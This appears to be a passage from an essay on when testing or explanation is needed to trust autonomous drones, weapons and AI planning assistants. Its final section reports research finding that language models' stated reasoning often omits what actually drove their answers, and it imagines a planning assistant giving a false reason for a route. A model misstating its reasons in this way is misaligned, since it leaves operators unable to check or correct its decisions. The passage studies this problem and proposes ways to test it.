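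*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) argues that an output needs no explanation if someone can verify it independently. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether the software is right. Mission planners need to check an output before the system leaves, just as doctors do a biopsy before treatment, but the only complete check on a forecast that a valley is safe is to fly through it. Even a safe flight doesn't show that the valley was the best route, because the drone didn't fly the other route.

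### What a clean record proves

If a drone completes 300 missions without a failure, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. At a true failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and at a higher rate it would be even lower.

For *n* missions without a failure, the upper limit *p* is the solution of

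(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is close to 3/n when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. Ruling out rarer failures quickly becomes impractical:

| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed without a failure | Time at five missions a day |
|---|---|---|
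| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 20 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 16 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 164 years |

If one mission fails, the operator needs 473 missions instead of 299 to support the 1 percent limit.

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The Army would have needed about 60,000 friendly sorties without a mistake to rule out a rate that high, and the whole war had about 41,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses driverless cars as its example of systems that need such "ultra-high reliability" that showing it through failure-free tests alone would take infeasibly long. Other kinds of evidence may help, but the paper describes how to combine them with test results in a statistically sound way as an open question.

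The calculation is also valid only if the missions are independent. If the drone flew ten missions a day for 30 days, and the day's weather largely determines whether it fails, the record is closer to 30 tests than to 300. It then supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023) includes an assessor's doubts about independence in the reliability calculation.

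The mix of conditions matters even more. If the drone flew 290 of its missions in calm weather and ten in storms, the storm flights alone support only the claim that its failure rate in storms is below 26 percent. An operator who cites "under 1 percent" for a flight in a storm is relying almost entirely on results from calm weather.

The upper limit isn't a best estimate either. Suppose the operator could also send a crewed helicopter, which fails on 0.5 percent of such missions. The helicopter looks more reliable when compared with the drone's 1 percent upper limit. But if the calculation starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the drone's expected failure rate is about 0.33 percent. Other starting assumptions give other answers. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that using upper limits out of caution can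 lead to worse decisions later, and recommend combining the record with everything else that is known.

Knowledge of the decision model is part of that "everything else". If the planner's formula doesn't include the weight of the load, engineers know without a test that a heavier load won't change the drone's choice of route, although it may still stop the drone from arriving. If they know the planner estimates wind poorly in gullies, a clean record over open ground should reassure them less about flights through gullies. An explanation can therefore help an operator judge which untested conditions resemble the tested ones.

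### Rare conditions and enemies

Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. A test would have revealed this only if the moon had been in the right place. Once people had seen the mistake, the moon's colour and shape made the cause easy to guess without an explanation method.

An enemy can look for weaknesses that testing missed. Suppose one pattern of radio interference in 1,000 makes a supply drone misjudge its height. A test of 300 missions, each with a randomly chosen pattern, has a 74 percent chance of missing it. Failures will stay rare as long as the drone meets these patterns by chance, but an enemy who discovers the dangerous one can broadcast it on every flight. The old failure rate is then almost useless for predicting the outcome of the next mission. Testers need to search for weaknesses deliberately,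 and access to the decision model would help them decide where to look.

### Many vehicles at once

Tests and explanations of one vehicle can both miss what a group will do. Imagine ten supply drones with the usual planner, on a day when the ridge scores 30 and the valley 27. Each additional drone on a route adds one percentage point of collision risk for the others. Once a minute until take-off, every drone recalculates from the routes that the others are planning to fly:

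- If all ten plan to use the valley, each scores it at 27 + 9 = 36 and the empty ridge at 30, so all ten switch to the ridge.
- If all ten plan to use the ridge, each scores it at 30 + 9 = 39 and the empty valley at 27, so all ten switch back.

Every time the ten drones take off, they all crowd onto the same route. If they chose one at a time, six or seven would take the valley, and every drone would score 32 or 33. Solo flights would not reveal this problem, however many were run. Each drone's explanation, that the other route is less crowded, would be accurate but would not reveal it either. Waymo's cars had a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut, when a cautious rule for one car caused a backlog because hundreds followed it at once.

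Engineers can test the whole group in simulation or check it with a formal model, as Farooq and Iqbal did with teams of five to seven drones. However, each added drone multiplies the number of possible combinations of states. If each drone can be in 20 states, five drones have 3.2 million combinations and seven have 1.28 billion. An operator who enlarges a tested group should therefore treat it as a partly new system.

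### Why accurate advice can fail

A reliable system can still lead to bad decisions when a person has to decide whether to follow it. This is Buijsman's main reply to those who judge AI by accuracy alone. In one experiment he describes, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent of the time with advice from software that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the software, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time.

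In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from software. Recruiters whose software was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose software was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. People in the earlier study relied too little on good advice, while these recruiters relied on it too much. Testing the software alone would not have predicted either result.

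It is less clear that explanations solve this. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement, and that his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better results overall. A study of reasoning puzzles offers some evidence for explanations. People who received only answers from a chatbot kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped, whereas people who also received explanations relied on it less, which is an improvement only when the answers are bad.

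Buijsman recommends using AI in ways that leave people able to explain the final decision. For the supply drone, opaque software could report likely gusts on both routes, and the operator could choose the route. That would work before departure, but not for decisions the drone makes after it loses contact. Those decisions depend on the drone's reliability and the limits the operator has set.

### Readable models from the start

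Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, engineers could use the explanation instead. As with surrogate trees, the user can't tell where the explanation is wrong. Even if the explanation and the model always gave the same answers, they might reach them for different reasons.

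DARPA's call for explainable AI proposals included a chart in which more accurate types of models were harder to explain. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. In her experience, simple models often do about as well when the data consist of meaningful measurements. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models improved the predictions much more, because it helped the team find errors in the data.

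Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models can do well. In a noisy problem, the same measurements can lead to different outcomes, so even the best model makes many errors, and many different models do about equally well. Among so many, some are likely to be simple. Image recognition is different because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. In such problems, complex neural networks do much better than simple models.

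This suggests splitting the supply drone's software into two parts. A neural network could estimate the wind from camera images, and a readable formula could choose the route from the wind, flight time and battery charge. Whether a drone survives a gusty ridge depends partly on chance, so a simple formula might be almost as accurate as a complex model. Engineers would still have to test the network thoroughly because its wind estimate could be wrong, but the operator could see the estimate and compare it with a forecast.

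*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends readable models by default when outcomes are noisy and evidence from similar problems shows that such models perform well. The second condition matters here because Rudin's examples are mostly single predictions, such as whether someone will commit another crime, while a vehicle makes hundreds of decisions in a row, each affecting the next.

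*No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models still need explaining. The trees that Farooq and Iqbal made from drone policies support this objection, since they have about 1,800 decision points. Operators could use a practical test instead of a definition, and count a model as readable enough if people who have studied it can predict what it will do.

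A readable model helps only the people who are allowed to read it. *Through a Glass, Darkly* reports that little is generally disclosed about how military AI systems work, including those that help the Israeli military generate targets in Gaza. It also reports that there is little clear guidance on how well commanders must understand these systems. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence site, warns that commanders who can't explain a system's conclusion may not meet the standard of accountability in their doctrine.

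Secrecy hinders testing less than it hinders explanation, because an operator can test a drone without seeing its code. But an organisation can also withhold test results, and the Patriot crews never received the important ones.

### When a language model writes the plan

Language models such as Claude now help plan military operations. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helped generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Summers argues that such systems produce verdicts faster than anyone can question them or understand the reasoning. He wants governments to decide in advance which judgements must remain human, including whether a lawful strike is wise given its political effects.

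For the supply drone, an order could become a plan in four steps:

1. The commander writes, "Get the blood to the outpost by 10:00 and stay away from the village."
2. A language model turns this into a formal task with a goal, a deadline and a banned area.
3. A conventional planner searches for a route that satisfies the formal task.
4. The language model describes the plan in ordinary language for the operator to approve.

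At the third step, the planner can check that the battery will last, that each action is possible when the drone reaches it, and that the route avoids the banned area, but it can't check whether the formal task matches the order. If the commander meant local time and the language model wrote 10:00 in Coordinated Universal Time, the planner might return a valid plan that delivers the blood three hours late. If the language model left out the village, the planned route could pass over it.

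The operator should therefore check the formal task before reading the description of the plan. Simple software with fixed templates could display the task as a short list of the destination, deadline with time zone, banned areas and risk limit. Having the language model produce this list would be less safe, because it might repeat the original order instead of the task it actually wrote. Robbins similarly argues that people can verify the individual assertions in generated text even though they can't verify the text as a whole.

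A language model can also give reasons for its plan, but those may not be what produced it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Similarly, a planning assistant might choose the ridge because an old message in its files recommended it, but give the flight time as its reason.

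Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), looked for contradictions without planting hints. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y, and also whether Y was bigger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both questions, with plausible reasons each time. This happened at a rate of 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on this test but poorly on Anthropic's, so consistent answers are weak evidence that the stated reasons are complete. All these models are now old, and an operator would need results for the model in use.

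Language models have a similar problem when they explain another system. In an experiment by Kim, Mun and colleagues with game-playing policies, the explanations became much more accurate after software tested their claims.

Operators can test a planning assistant's stated reasons in much the same way. If the reason given for choosing the valley is wind on the ridge, they can remove the wind from the assistant's input and run the order again. If it still chooses the valley, the wind was probably not the deciding reason. They should repeat the test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

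### Matching the evidence to the task

How much testing and explanation an operator needs depends on how often the mission recurs, how bad a failure would be, and how far the conditions differ from those already tested:

| Task | What to test | What to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Routine deliveries in familiar conditions | Several hundred similar missions, with new tests after each update | Known weaknesses |
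| A first mission in new conditions | Simulations of those conditions, then low-stakes flights | Which inputs affect the choice, and at what thresholds |
| An attack where civilians may be present | Error rates in similar terrain, with deliberate attempts to deceive the weapon | What it can mistake for a target, and when it will stop |
| A mission with many vehicles | The whole group at full size | What could make many vehicles change their plans together |
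| A plan drafted by a language model | The planner's checks, and reruns with one fact changed | The formal task, in a list the operator can compare with the order |

A good track record can be enough for routine deliveries, where explaining every flight would mostly waste the operator's time. It provides too little evidence for a first flight in a storm, so understanding the decision model matters more in that case. If the policy is opaque, the operator may have to gain that understanding through simulation.

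Attacking near civilians with an autonomous weapon requires both test results and an explanation of when the weapon fails, because even a rare error can kill people and an enemy may try to cause one. If tests can't show a low enough error rate and nobody can explain when the weapon fails, the commander should restrict it to an area without civilians or not use it.

Operators can also change a mission to fit the evidence they have. If the supply drone has flown in only ten storms, they could have it carry blankets over empty ground in the next one and send the blood in a crewed vehicle.
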